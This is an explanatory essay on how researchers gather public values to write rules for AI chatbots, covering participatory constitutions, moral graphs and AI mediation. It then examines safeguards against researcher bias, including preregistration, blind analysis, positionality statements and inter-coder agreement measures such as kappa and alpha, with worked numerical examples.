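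In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They did not talk to one another, so the project was closer to a vote than to a full deliberation. The numbers and choices at each stage, as *Collective Constitutional AI* reports them, were:

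| Stage | Material | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 US adults | To admit only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it |
| Starting statements | 21 statements | What to write, with seven based on Anthropic's own constitution |
| Participation | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | To require 30 votes before a person could add a statement |
| Moderation | 275 statements left | Which statements to remove or reword |
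| Selection | 95 ideas | How to split statements into ideas and where to set the cut-off |
| Drafting | 75 principles | Which ideas to merge and how to word them |

The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the screening left out anyone who took no interest in AI. Staff added the screen because pilots without it had produced poor data. The typical participant voted on about 38 statements, or at most one in seven of those that survived moderation. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement, not per person.)

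Nine of the project researchers' 21 starting statements appear in the final constitution, either alone or merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution, and one of them, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", ended up in exactly Anthropic's original wording. The researchers think their starting statements made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Participants did vote for these statements and might have suggested similar ones themselves. But the researchers found the two constitutions shared about half their concepts, and some of that overlap came from statements staff had supplied.

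Moderators then removed three-quarters of the submitted statements. Using criteria set in advance, they cut statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it. They had to use judgement about what was irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the chatbot that ability. That made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but an agent with access to email could report a crime, so a developer might now want to know how people would have voted on that statement.

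To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. (Together they exceed the 1,002 participants that the paper reports.) The score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the other:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

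Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. It has 88% support overall but scores 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the less popular statement would qualify.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper, objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this objection because the smaller group can block a statement, but it protects only minorities that the software happens to separate into their own group. If people with disabilities made up 10% of each group and all of them opposed a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would still score 0.81 and pass.

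The researchers counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, partly to make training more likely to succeed. The resulting cut-off was not based on any principle of democracy. Chance also affected which statements passed. A statement with 85% support in both groups scores 0.7225, almost exactly at the cut-off. If the votes were evenly spread, each statement received about 139 votes, about 49 of them from the smaller group. The standard error of the score would then be about 0.05, so a different sample of voters could easily have put such a statement on the other side of the cut-off.

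The score also kept disagreements out of the constitution. Two of the starting statements took opposite sides on whether individual liberty should come before the common good, and neither passed. The final text has no rule for that conflict, and the researchers acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

Next, three people separately merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. One participant had asked for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum". Staff combined this with two other statements into a call for information that reflects "all sides of a situation", which applies to far more than politics.

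Finally, staff turned the statements into instructions that begin "Choose the response that...". During training, a model uses one of these instructions to pick the better of two replies, and its choices shape the finished chatbot. The format turns a prohibition into a comparison. "The AI should never provide misinformation" seems to have become "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation". An honest mistake might be acceptable under the new wording, although the participants' version rules out false statements.

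The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and language. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the other began one about a girl alone at home. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Staff wrote prompts like this one to bring out differences, so the example doesn't show how often the models diverged. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles. The votes also don't show whether people wanted to ban ghost stories or just didn't want an AI system to frighten them.

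### Moral graphs, the Habermas Machine and OpenAI's study

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise the public constitution for principles too vague to guide a model, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts from particular situations. They recruited 500 Americans, who each picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The process then had three steps:

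1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider, and summarised the answer as a "values card" listing what someone with that value pays attention to. The participant could edit the card until satisfied.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three stories each and judged whether the person had become wiser.
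3. If most of those who judged a change thought it wise, the researchers added an arrow between the two values. A ranking method originally designed for web pages then found the values to which the arrows led.

The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants have more control here than in the Anthropic project, because they can correct the summary of their own view. But the researchers' definition of a value limits what participants can say. The definition, which follows the philosopher Charles Taylor, covers only criteria that people use to make choices and consider part of living well. When someone begins with "Abortion is murder", the chatbot treats it as a slogan and asks what lies behind it. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that many conflicts between values are illusory and disappear under such questioning, and they built this assumption into the interview.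 Someone who believes that abortion is murder and wants the chatbot to say so cannot record that view on a card.

Another problem is that a "yes" may partly reflect good storytelling, because the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change in the stories look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would be to show half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If 70% approve of the move from value A to value B and 60% approve of the reverse, most of the approval comes from the story.

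Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses people's individual opinions to draft statements for the group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. The participants discussed public policy, not AI, but researchers could use the same method to draft principles for a model. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote their opinions. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The machine simulated an election from these predictions and showed the group the leading drafts. Participants ranked those drafts, criticised the winner and then ranked revised versions.

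In a separate test, the researchers compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, participants they had trained and offered a bonus for each winning statement. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. A set of 155 outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human ones to represent the writer's own opinion. But they saw no clear difference in how fairly the two summarised the group's views, so the human mediators' opinions may have affected the tone more than the content.

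The machine's designers still have to choose how to combine the rankings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, discusses an earlier version that could either weigh everyone equally or consider only the least satisfied person. Suppose five people would rate one draft 7, 7, 6, 6 and 2 out of 7, and would all rate another draft 5. Weighing everyone equally favors the first draft, which averages 5.6, while considering only the least satisfied person favors the second, because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 2. The essay also warns that the prediction model may misread people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less say even under an equal voting rule.

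*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that searching for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. A statement describing a disagreement would be a reasonable outcome for a policy debate, but a developer would find it harder to train a model on.

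In its 2025 study, OpenAI used participants' rankings to draft changes to its Model Spec in two ways: a researcher proposed some, and an automated procedure produced others. In the automated procedure, a reasoning model looked for patterns where participants disagreed with the current Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that made an AI model applying the Spec agree more closely with participants' rankings. OpenAI tried two versions, giving the reasoning model either large batches of conversations or one conversation at a time. The proposals overlapped substantially, as one would expect when both versions relied on the same model's reading of the Spec.

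OpenAI says the researcher could draw subtler conclusions than the automated procedure. In one case, the researcher inferred that participants would want a reply to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the procedure missed. The inference is sensible, but an analyst's prior views have the most influence on conclusions that go beyond what people wrote. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy and practical limits. They had good reason to, since participants judged single conversations and could not see risks such as mass manipulation, but their review means the published changes mix what participants wanted with what OpenAI thought wise.

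The four projects gave participants different amounts of control over how others interpreted their views:

| Method | Who interprets | Can participants reject the interpretation? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Staff who remove, merge and reword statements | They vote on statements but not on the finished principles |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | GPT-4, using the researchers' definition of a value | They can edit their card and reject a story's conclusion, but not the definition |
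| Habermas Machine | Models trained to find statements that people will endorse | They can rank and criticise drafts, but one draft always wins |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | A researcher or reasoning model, then internal reviewers | No |

### One statement, two rules

Even a careful drafter with a clear statement has to interpret it. The participant who wanted balanced information on "both sides of the political spectrum" could have meant either of these rules:

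- **Equal space:** When people disagree along political lines, present each side's case at equal length.
- **Proportion:** Give each position as much weight as the evidence for it deserves, whichever side holds it.

Both are reasonable readings of "balanced". If a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, the two rules might produce similar replies, since the evidence is mixed and much of the dispute is about values. But if the user asks whether climate change is real, a model following the equal-space rule would give doubters half the answer, while one following the proportion rule would say yes and mention the doubters briefly, if at all. Anthropic's public model did something in between, declining to judge whether climate change is real but reporting an overwhelming scientific consensus that it is.

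The vote on the original statement can't settle which rule to use. Suppose 86% of people in each opinion group agree with it, made up of 46% who have equal space in mind and 40% who have proportion in mind. The statement scores 0.74 and enters the constitution. If people had instead voted on the two rules and supported only the one they meant, the rules would have scored 0.21 and 0.16, far too low to pass.

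A drafter could avoid the choice by writing "be balanced", but that leaves the interpretation to the model. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing constitutions, cites an experiment in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made chatbots relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. Specific rules therefore give the drafter more influence, but they also let participants see the drafter's interpretation and object to it.

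### Asking participants, or drafting twice

In member checking, qualitative researchers take a draft back to participants and ask whether it matches what they meant. In Anthropic's project, this would have meant a second vote on the 75 finished principles. OpenAI recognises the need for such a step, writing that it could learn the "ground truth" only by asking people directly about a proposed change.

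The Habermas Machine provides some of the best evidence that participants' comments improve a draft. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put effort into criticising the original, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment. All 245 participants wrote criticisms, but only some of the new drafts took these into account. Participants ranked the drafts that used their criticisms higher, even when the researchers controlled for length.

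The criticisms also gave minority opinions more weight in the statements. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements, measured by text similarity, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If a statement should reflect the balance of opinion in the group, the originals were closer. People who dislike a draft have more reason to criticise it, so a researcher who accepts every correction may give them too much weight.

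These results come from small groups whose members saw an answer to their own comments within minutes. A researcher who emails participants a list of principles months later might learn less. People may also approve a wording out of politeness, or because they don't want to reread their answers. In Barari and colleagues' chatbot experiments, participants tended to accept even wrong codes. This makes it hard to interpret approval rates such as the 89% of participants in the moral graph study who thought their value had ended up in a fair place.

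Researchers could estimate the effect of politeness by including a decoy, a draft that clearly contradicts what the participant said. Let p be the share of people who approve the decoy, a the share who approve the real draft, and t the share who truly agree with it. If people who disagree approve the real draft as often as they approve the decoy, then:

a = t + (1 − t)p, so t = (a − p) / (1 − p)

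With 89% approval of the real draft and 30% approval of the decoy, true agreement would be 84%. If half the participants approved the decoy, true agreement would be 78%. These estimates are rough because people may find it easier to reject an obvious error than a subtle one, and true agreement would then be lower.

Another safeguard is to have two teams draft rules from the same statements without seeing each other's work. Neither team can then defer to the other, and differences between their rules show which statements need interpretation. For example, one team might write the equal-space rule and the other the proportion rule. Anthropic's project came close to this, since three people merged the statements separately, but their final consensus doesn't show where they had disagreed. Publishing all three versions would have shown this with almost no extra work.

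Some researchers value such differences for their own sake. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, held workshops with 12 people about AI research assistants that had behaved in ways they didn't want. Two of the researchers grouped the material separately and then discussed their interpretations. They chose not to calculate how often they agreed, because they wanted to explore different readings of the values involved rather than show that one reading was reliable.

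The two safeguards catch different errors. Two teams from the same company may both assume that "balanced" means proportional to the evidence, and because they agree, neither would notice the shared bias. Participants, who come from outside the company, could say that they meant something else. But participants who see only one draft may not notice that another reading was possible, and a second team's draft can show them one.

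The methods therefore work better together. The two teams draft their rules separately, and participants see how each rule would change a model's reply before choosing one or "neither". Politeness matters less here because participants can't please both teams. If 54% of 200 participants prefer the proportion rule and the rest prefer equal space, the margin of error is about 7 points, too large to show which rule most people prefer. With the same split among 1,000 participants, the margin falls to about 3 points, small enough to show a narrow majority for the proportion rule. The developer would still have to decide whether such a narrow majority should set the default for everyone.

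## Recording expectations and fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers who decide how to count answers after seeing them know which method would give the result they hoped for. They can avoid this by writing down their expectations and fixing the analysis before they look at the data.

### Written expectations and a plan

Before anyone sees the answers, each team member privately writes down:

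- the result they expect
- the result they hope for
- a result that would change their mind

Researchers record their expectations separately because a junior researcher who hears the project lead predict 65% may well write 60%. Someone outside the team keeps the dated notes until the analysis is finished. The notes should stay out of the instructions for any AI model that interviews participants or codes their answers. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, put their hypotheses into their AI interviewer's system prompt.

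Suppose a team wants to know what share of people want an AI system to refuse a lawful but harmful request. It asks 1,000 people what a chatbot should do when an adult requests a plan for living on 500 calories a day for a month. The participants answer in their own words. Three team members wrote these notes beforehand:

| Team member | Expected share for refusal | Hoped-for result | Would change their mind |
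|---|---|---|---|
| Policy researcher | 65% | A clear majority for refusal | Under 40%, if participants knew the health risks |
| Engineer | 35% | A minority, since users complain about refusals | Over 60%, including among people who diet |
| Statistician | 50% | No preference | Under 40% or over 60% |

The team then agrees on codes, exclusions, thresholds and a rule that links the numbers to a conclusion:

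- Each answer gets one code: "refuse", "help with a warning", "help" or "unclear".
- An answer that rejects the diet plan but suggests seeing a doctor counts as "refuse".
- The team leaves out people who fail an attention check or think the request is illegal.
- Unclear answers stay in the total.
- If the whole 95% interval for "refuse" is above 50%, the team will write that most people want a refusal. If the whole interval is below 50%, it will write that fewer than half do. Otherwise it will write that people are divided.

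Suppose the exclusions remove 80 people. Of the remaining 920, 414 want a refusal, 230 want help with a warning, 230 want help without one, and 46 are unclear. The share who want a refusal is 45%, with an interval from 41.8% to 48.2%, so the team has to write that fewer than half want a refusal.

Without a plan, the policy researcher could have left out the 46 unclear answers. The share would then be 47.4%, with an interval from 44.1% to 50.7%, and the researcher would conclude that people are divided. Counting "help with a warning" as a wish for caution would give 70%. Each of these choices is defensible, but a team that has committed to one of them can't switch to another just because it prefers the result.

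The notes also help identify interpretive bias, because a note written before the study is better evidence of what a coder expected than anyone's memory afterwards.

### Preregistration and open-ended answers

Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan of their analysis before they see the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the published study and look for departures. Willroth and Atherton (2024) define a departure as any discrepancy between what researchers said they would do and what they did. They point out that researchers can have good reasons to depart from a plan, but readers can judge those reasons only if the researchers report the change.

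In the diet example, the team could guess the codes beforehand. In longer interviews, codes often come from reading the text, so the team can't register them in advance. It can still register how it will find them. With 200 interviews, for example, it could pick 40 at random, write a codebook from them, register the codebook and then apply it to the other 160. Reporting results from only those 160 would slightly widen the margin of error, from 6.9 to 7.7 percentage points for a result of 45%.

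The larger problem is that the first 40 interviews may miss some themes. A theme that comes up in 10 of the 200 transcripts has about a 10% chance of appearing in none of the 40, so the plan needs a rule for adding codes later. The team might allow a new code if it rereads every transcript with that code in mind and tells readers that the code was added later.

Preregistration limits how a team counts its codes much more than how coders read the answers. Even with a complete codebook, coders have decisions to make, as the moderators in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project did despite having preset criteria. In the diet study, someone might write, "I'd want it to talk him out of it." A coder could read that as "refuse" or as "help with a warning", and no plan can anticipate every such sentence.

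### How well researchers keep to their plans

Many plans are too vague to settle the choices they are meant to cover. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 psychology studies with their preregistrations and found that the plans often lacked methodological detail and that researchers frequently departed from them without saying so. The plans worked better for definitions of variables than for other parts of the studies. Most inconsistencies concerned data collection, statistical models and exclusions. Changing the last two is the easiest way for an analyst to alter a result after seeing it.

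Researchers who combine the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis do no better. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* examined 100 preregistered meta-analyses and found that the typical plan covered 13 of 23 important decisions. All 100 departed from their plans, typically in nine ways, eight of them undisclosed. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson's team checked 92 published studies that had registered their methods for recording the brain's electrical activity, and found that only 15 had fully kept to their plans. Clayson suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report changes they consider minor, and doesn't think the result implies fraud.

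*Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* found that an extensive preregistration template produced tighter plans than another common format, and that peer-reviewed plans were tighter still. But of the 19 published articles the researchers could check, 14 contained undeclared departures from the plans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*, authors who submit to *Psychological Science* must now state what they preregistered and whether they departed from it.

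It is also unclear whether preregistration, as researchers currently practise it, reduces bias. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. If preregistration kept researchers from adjusting their analyses until they got a statistically significant result, the preregistered studies should have had fewer such results and smaller effects. The team found no clear difference in either. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging about 960 participants compared with 537.

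Researchers chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A precise plan may also work when researchers follow it, and the result might not show it because so many of them don't. But a reader shouldn't trust a value elicitation study more just because it has a registration number. The reader has to open the plan and compare it with the report.

### Blind analysis

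Blind analysis lets researchers look at their data before they settle on a plan. A colleague alters the data to hide the result, and the analysts choose their exclusions and statistical model using the altered version. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) explain in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* that the analysts can still check data quality and look for outliers (unusually extreme values).

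Suppose the team in the diet study also wants to compare daily users of AI with people who never use it. Eight participants rate how strongly they want the chatbot to refuse, from 1 to 7. A colleague shuffles the group labels and hides the real ones from the analysts:

| Participant | Rating | Seconds taken | Real group | Shuffled group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 41 | Daily user | Non-user |
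| 2 | 3 | 55 | Daily user | Daily user |
| 3 | 3 | 38 | Daily user | Non-user |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | Daily user | Non-user |
| 5 | 4 | 47 | Non-user | Daily user |
| 6 | 5 | 60 | Non-user | Daily user |
| 7 | 5 | 52 | Non-user | Non-user |
| 8 | 6 | 44 | Non-user | Daily user |

Participant 4 answered in four seconds, and the analysts have to decide whether to keep that answer. With the real labels, non-users' preference for refusal is on average 1.25 points stronger than daily users'. Dropping participant 4 would widen the gap to 2.33 points, so anyone hoping to find a difference would be tempted to do it.

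With the shuffled labels, the non-users' average is 0.25 points lower than the daily users', and dropping participant 4 widens the gap to 1.17 points. Neither figure reflects the real gap, so the analysts have to decide whether to drop participant 4 by asking whether anyone can read the question in four seconds. If they decide to exclude everyone who took less than ten seconds, the colleague restores the labels, and the analysts run the analysis they chose and report a gap of 2.33 points.

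A single share, such as the 45% who want a refusal, has no group labels to shuffle, so the colleague could instead replace the names of the codes with random letters. The statistician who sets the exclusions then doesn't know which letter stands for "refuse". Coders are much harder to blind, because they can't code an opinion without reading it. They may also guess a participant's group from a remark such as "I ask it something every morning".

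### The Many-Analysts Religion Project

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam tested blind analysis against preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project, which gave the same data to many independent teams. They describe the results in *A many-analysts approach to the relation between religiosity and well-being* (2022). Teams had to answer two questions:

1. Do religious people report greater well-being?
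2. Does the link between religiosity and well-being depend on how normal and desirable people in a country consider religion to be?

The organisers thought using many independent teams suited this topic, partly because of concerns that scholars' own beliefs or religiously oriented funders might bias research on religion. They note the irony that such funders supported their own project.

The data came from 10,535 people in 24 countries, who had answered nine questions about their religiosity and 18 about their well-being. The organisers randomly assigned teams to either preregistration or blind analysis. Of the 173 teams that signed up, 120 finished, 61 using preregistration and 59 using blind analysis. The preregistering teams filled in a template without seeing the data. The blind-analysis teams got a version in which the organisers had shuffled the well-being scores among people in the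 same country. This kept each country's average the same but removed any link between a person's religiosity and well-being. All the teams submitted their plans before they received the real data.

Alexandra Sarafoglou, Suzanne Hoogeveen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers report in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* that 24 of the 61 teams that preregistered (39%) said they had departed from their plan, compared with 10 of the 59 blinded teams (17%). The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. Ten of the 11 teams that changed their exclusion rules had preregistered, according to the organisers' post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*. The blinded teams had already seen the unusual values that lead researchers to change such rules.

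The organisers had also expected blind analysis to save time, but it didn't. They conclude that both methods took about the same time, but in their main test they only looked at whether blinding was faster. The blinded teams reported more hours on average (33 compared with 24), and a test of whether blinding takes longer was inconclusive.

In the experiment, teams that had seen blinded data kept to their plans better. This doesn't show that their results were less biased, because the teams reported their own departures and a departure can improve an analysis. Every group also used at least one of the two methods, so the experiment can't show how much bias the methods prevented.

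The organisers also tested whether teams found what they expected. Before the analysis, each team rated on a seven-point scale how likely it thought each hypothesis was. About 72% considered the first likely and 71% the second. For the first hypothesis, all 99 teams whose results the organisers could put on a common scale found a positive link, with an interval that excluded zero. For the second, 97 of 101 teams found a positive effect, but only 66 had an interval that excluded zero.

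If expectations had influenced the analyses, teams that were more confident in a hypothesis should have reported stronger effects. For the first hypothesis, they reported slightly weaker ones, with a correlation between belief and result of −0.21 (95% interval −0.37 to −0.04). For the second, the correlation was 0.01 (−0.16 to 0.18), and even the upper limit of 0.18 would account for only about 3% of the variation in how the teams' results ranked. Many teams instead changed their minds after seeing the data. The share who thought the second hypothesis likely fell from 71% to 54%, while the share who thought the first likely rose to 85%.

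This is encouraging but weak evidence about value elicitation. Every team had fixed its plan in advance, so the safeguards may have prevented a correlation, or there may have been little bias to prevent. The organisers asked what teams expected, not what they hoped for. Half the teams said they knew little or nothing about religion and well-being, and they probably had less at stake than employees studying what people think of their own company's product. The teams also chose among numerical measures and statistical models, and didn't have to decide what a sentence meant.

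### Positionality statements and bracketing

Some researchers publish a positionality statement, which describes how their background, experiences and aims may have affected their work. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) contains a typical one. Its authors describe themselves as men from the Middle East, Southern Europe and North America who work mainly as academic and industry researchers, and they list their fields. They add that at least two of them took part in every step of the review, to diversify the biases in their judgements.

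Pownall and Cordoba, in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, argue that researchers' experiences and commitments influence their questions, data and interpretations, even in statistical work. They say that stating these openly helps readers see how different assumptions might have led to different conclusions. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) asks AI researchers to include such statements and points out that researchers need not disclose sensitive personal details. In a study of what people want from AI, readers would find it useful to know if everyone who coded the answers worked for the company whose chatbot the participants were discussing.

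*Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) found positionality statements in 23% of the papers it reviewed. Most briefly described the authors' identities without explaining how these might have affected the research. Pownall and Cordoba criticise such statements as tokenistic.

*Positionality and Its Problems* argues that researchers can't write a credible account of their own biases, because those biases limit what they notice. It adds that science reduces bias through open competition between researchers, and that personal disclosures undermine the norms that keep judgements of research impartial. The first point seems right about biases researchers don't know they have, but many researchers know what they hope to find. The more serious weakness is that disclosure doesn't correct a result. A reader who learns that a coder favours refusals can't work out whether the reported 45%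 should have been 40% or 44%.

Disclosure can also make readers less fair. In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) ran two experiments in which a total of 621 people read a research proposal by an invented Dr Lohr, who said they were or were not personally affected by the topic. In the second experiment, the topic was how people see vegans. Participants whose view of veganism was one standard deviation more favourable than average expected the findings to be about 0.36 standard deviations more credible if Dr Lohr was vegan. Those whose view was one standard deviation less favourable than average expected them to be about 0.64 standard deviations less credible. Participants had seen no findings, so they were judging the researcher by their own attitudes. The experiments tested a one-sentence disclosure, and a longer statement explaining the study's safeguards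 might work differently.

Writing such a statement could still help if it makes researchers examine their own assumptions. *Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* distinguishes this self-examination, called reflexivity, from disclosure, and warns that mechanical disclosure may do little to reduce bias. The experiments with Dr Lohr measured readers' reactions, so they can't show whether reflexivity changes how researchers interpret their data.

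Bracketing is an attempt to set one's assumptions aside while interviewing people or reading what they said. For example, a coder might list her assumptions beforehand, keep a diary of her reactions and reread passages that seemed to confirm her assumptions. This may well make her more careful. But she can believe she has set an assumption aside while it still affects how she reads, and nobody else can check whether it does.

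The private notes from the start of the study make such a check possible. If the policy researcher and the engineer code the same answers and get 63% and 37%, close to their predictions of 65% and 35%, at least one of them has probably not set those expectations aside. Readers would learn more from predictions published next to the results than from a list of the researchers' nationalities and fields.

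### Bias in the plan itself

A precise plan that the team follows can prevent analysts from choosing exclusions, thresholds or a headline because they like the outcome. It does not correct a choice that was already biased when the team wrote the plan. Suppose the policy researcher had written the plan for the diet study and counted "help with a warning" as a wish for caution. The team could register that plan, test it on blinded data, follow it exactly and report that 70% of people want caution. If the rule seemed natural to everyone on the team, they would all share the bias. Preregistered studies can still mislead when researchers justify their analytic choices poorly, as Replication Index points out.

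Fixing the analysis in advance does not remove bias introduced earlier in the study. A team that asks about a starvation diet will probably find more support for an AI refusing to help than one that asks about betting tips, however carefully either team plans its analysis. Coders can also still interpret ambiguous answers to fit their expectations, because the plan specifies which codes to use but not what every participant meant.

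The team can reduce the first of these problems by registering more than one way to count. In the diet study, it could commit to reporting both the share who want a refusal (45%) and the share who want either a refusal or a warning (70%). It can also use the private notes to choose who reviews each rule. The engineer, who expected 35%, has more reason than the policy researcher to question a rule that produces 70%. If everyone on the team hopes for the same result, they need to agree on the plan with someone outside the team who doesn't share that hope before they see the data.

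## Measuring agreement between coders

Researchers cannot settle in advance what a participant meant by "I'd want it to talk him out of it." They usually have two or more people code the same answers separately and measure how often the coders agree, which is called inter-coder reliability. Keene writes in *Spotlight on Qualitative Methods* that reviewers for medical and public health journals often ask for this measure and may doubt a study without it. A high figure shows that the coders use the codes in the same way, but they may still have misread the participants in the same way.

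Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, describes the procedure in detail. In outline, a team takes these steps:

1. **Write the codebook.** Each code gets a name, a definition and, ideally, examples. Coders can't keep a very long list in mind, and one guideline limits them to 30 or 40 codes in a sitting.
2. **Train the coders.** They study the codebook, try it on some answers and note where they were unsure.
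3. **Code independently.** At least two people label the same answers without consulting each other. Teams often do this for only 10% to 25% of the data.
4. **Compute agreement.** Someone who did none of the coding compares the labels, code by code, with a threshold that the team set beforehand.
5. **Resolve differences.** If a code falls short, that person asks the coders for their reasons, revises the definition and logs the change. The coders then try again.
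6. **Report.** Readers need to know who the coders were, which statistic and threshold they used, and how they settled disagreements.

In the fifth step, Halpin lets the original coders return to the same answers. Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, would instead bring in a new coder, who would have only the written definitions to work from. The original coders may remember what they decided last time.

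Researchers should report how often coders agreed before they discussed their coding. In the first round of coding for *Placement educators’ perspectives of international social work students’ sociopragmatic communication skills*, the coders agreed on 55% to 75% of quotations before discussion, depending on the level of coding, and on 100% afterwards. The 100% shows only that they kept talking until they agreed.

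### Kappa and alpha

Two coders who assigned labels at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would agree if each applied the code as often as they actually did but chose the answers at random.

Suppose two coders read 200 answers about chatbots and decide whether each person "wants the truth even when it is upsetting". Both say yes to 100 answers and no to 80. They disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to ten of them. Observed agreement is 180 out of 200, or 0.90. Each coder said yes to 110 answers, or 55%, so by chance they would both say yes 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the time and both say no 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of the time, which makes expected agreement 0.505. κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.505)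 / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's α works with more than two coders and with missing data, and it can treat small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones. In the example, α is also about 0.80.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off. Krippendorff asks for an α of at least 0.800 and allows tentative conclusions down to 0.667. Some guidelines recommend 0.8 to 0.9 on any measure. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch labels a κ of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) labels the same ranges "fair" and "moderate". Because the labels vary, readers should rely on the number instead.

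κ can be low for a rare code even when coders agree on almost every answer. Say the same coders both find a wish for religious guidance in two of the 200 answers, both find none in 190, and each find it alone in four of the other eight. They agree on 96% of answers, more than before. But each uses the code only six times, so chance alone would produce 94.2% agreement, and κ is 0.31. Similarly, in *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, two coders agreed 97.85% of the time with a κ of 0.41.

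Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.96 for the religious code. The team could report 0.31 or 0.96 for the same labels, which is a good reason to choose the measure before coding starts. The low figure is more informative here because when one coder found a wish for religious guidance, the other found it only one time in three. The high figure mostly reflects how easily the coders agreed that everyone else hadn't mentioned religion.

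These problems get worse when the team double-codes only part of the data. If it double-codes 20 of the 200 answers and gets a κ of 0.80, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1. Those 20 are also more likely than not to include none of the six answers that a coder gave the religious code.

### When both coders make the same mistake

Now suppose the researchers go back to the 200 participants and ask whether they want the truth even when it is upsetting, and only 60 say yes. The study reported 55%, but the correct figure is 30%.

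This could happen if both coders learned in training to apply the code to anyone who asked for "facts" or "honesty". Many of those people may only have wanted a chatbot that gets dates and doses right. Kappa is still 0.80 because the formula uses only the two coders' labels. In the model from the first section, the extra 25 points are shared bias, S, which cancels out in any comparison between the coders.

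Discussing their disagreements wouldn't help the coders much either. However they settle the 20 answers they split on, the final count will be between 100 and 120, or 50% to 60%. At least 40 of the 100 answers they both labelled "yes" must be wrong, and they won't discuss those because they agreed on them.

Kappa can also miss a steady difference between the coders. Suppose that the first coder had said yes to all 20 of the disputed answers:

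| | Ten disputed answers each | All 20 from the first coder |
|---|---|---|
| First coder's share of "yes" | 55% | 60% |
| Second coder's share of "yes" | 55% | 50% |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.80 |

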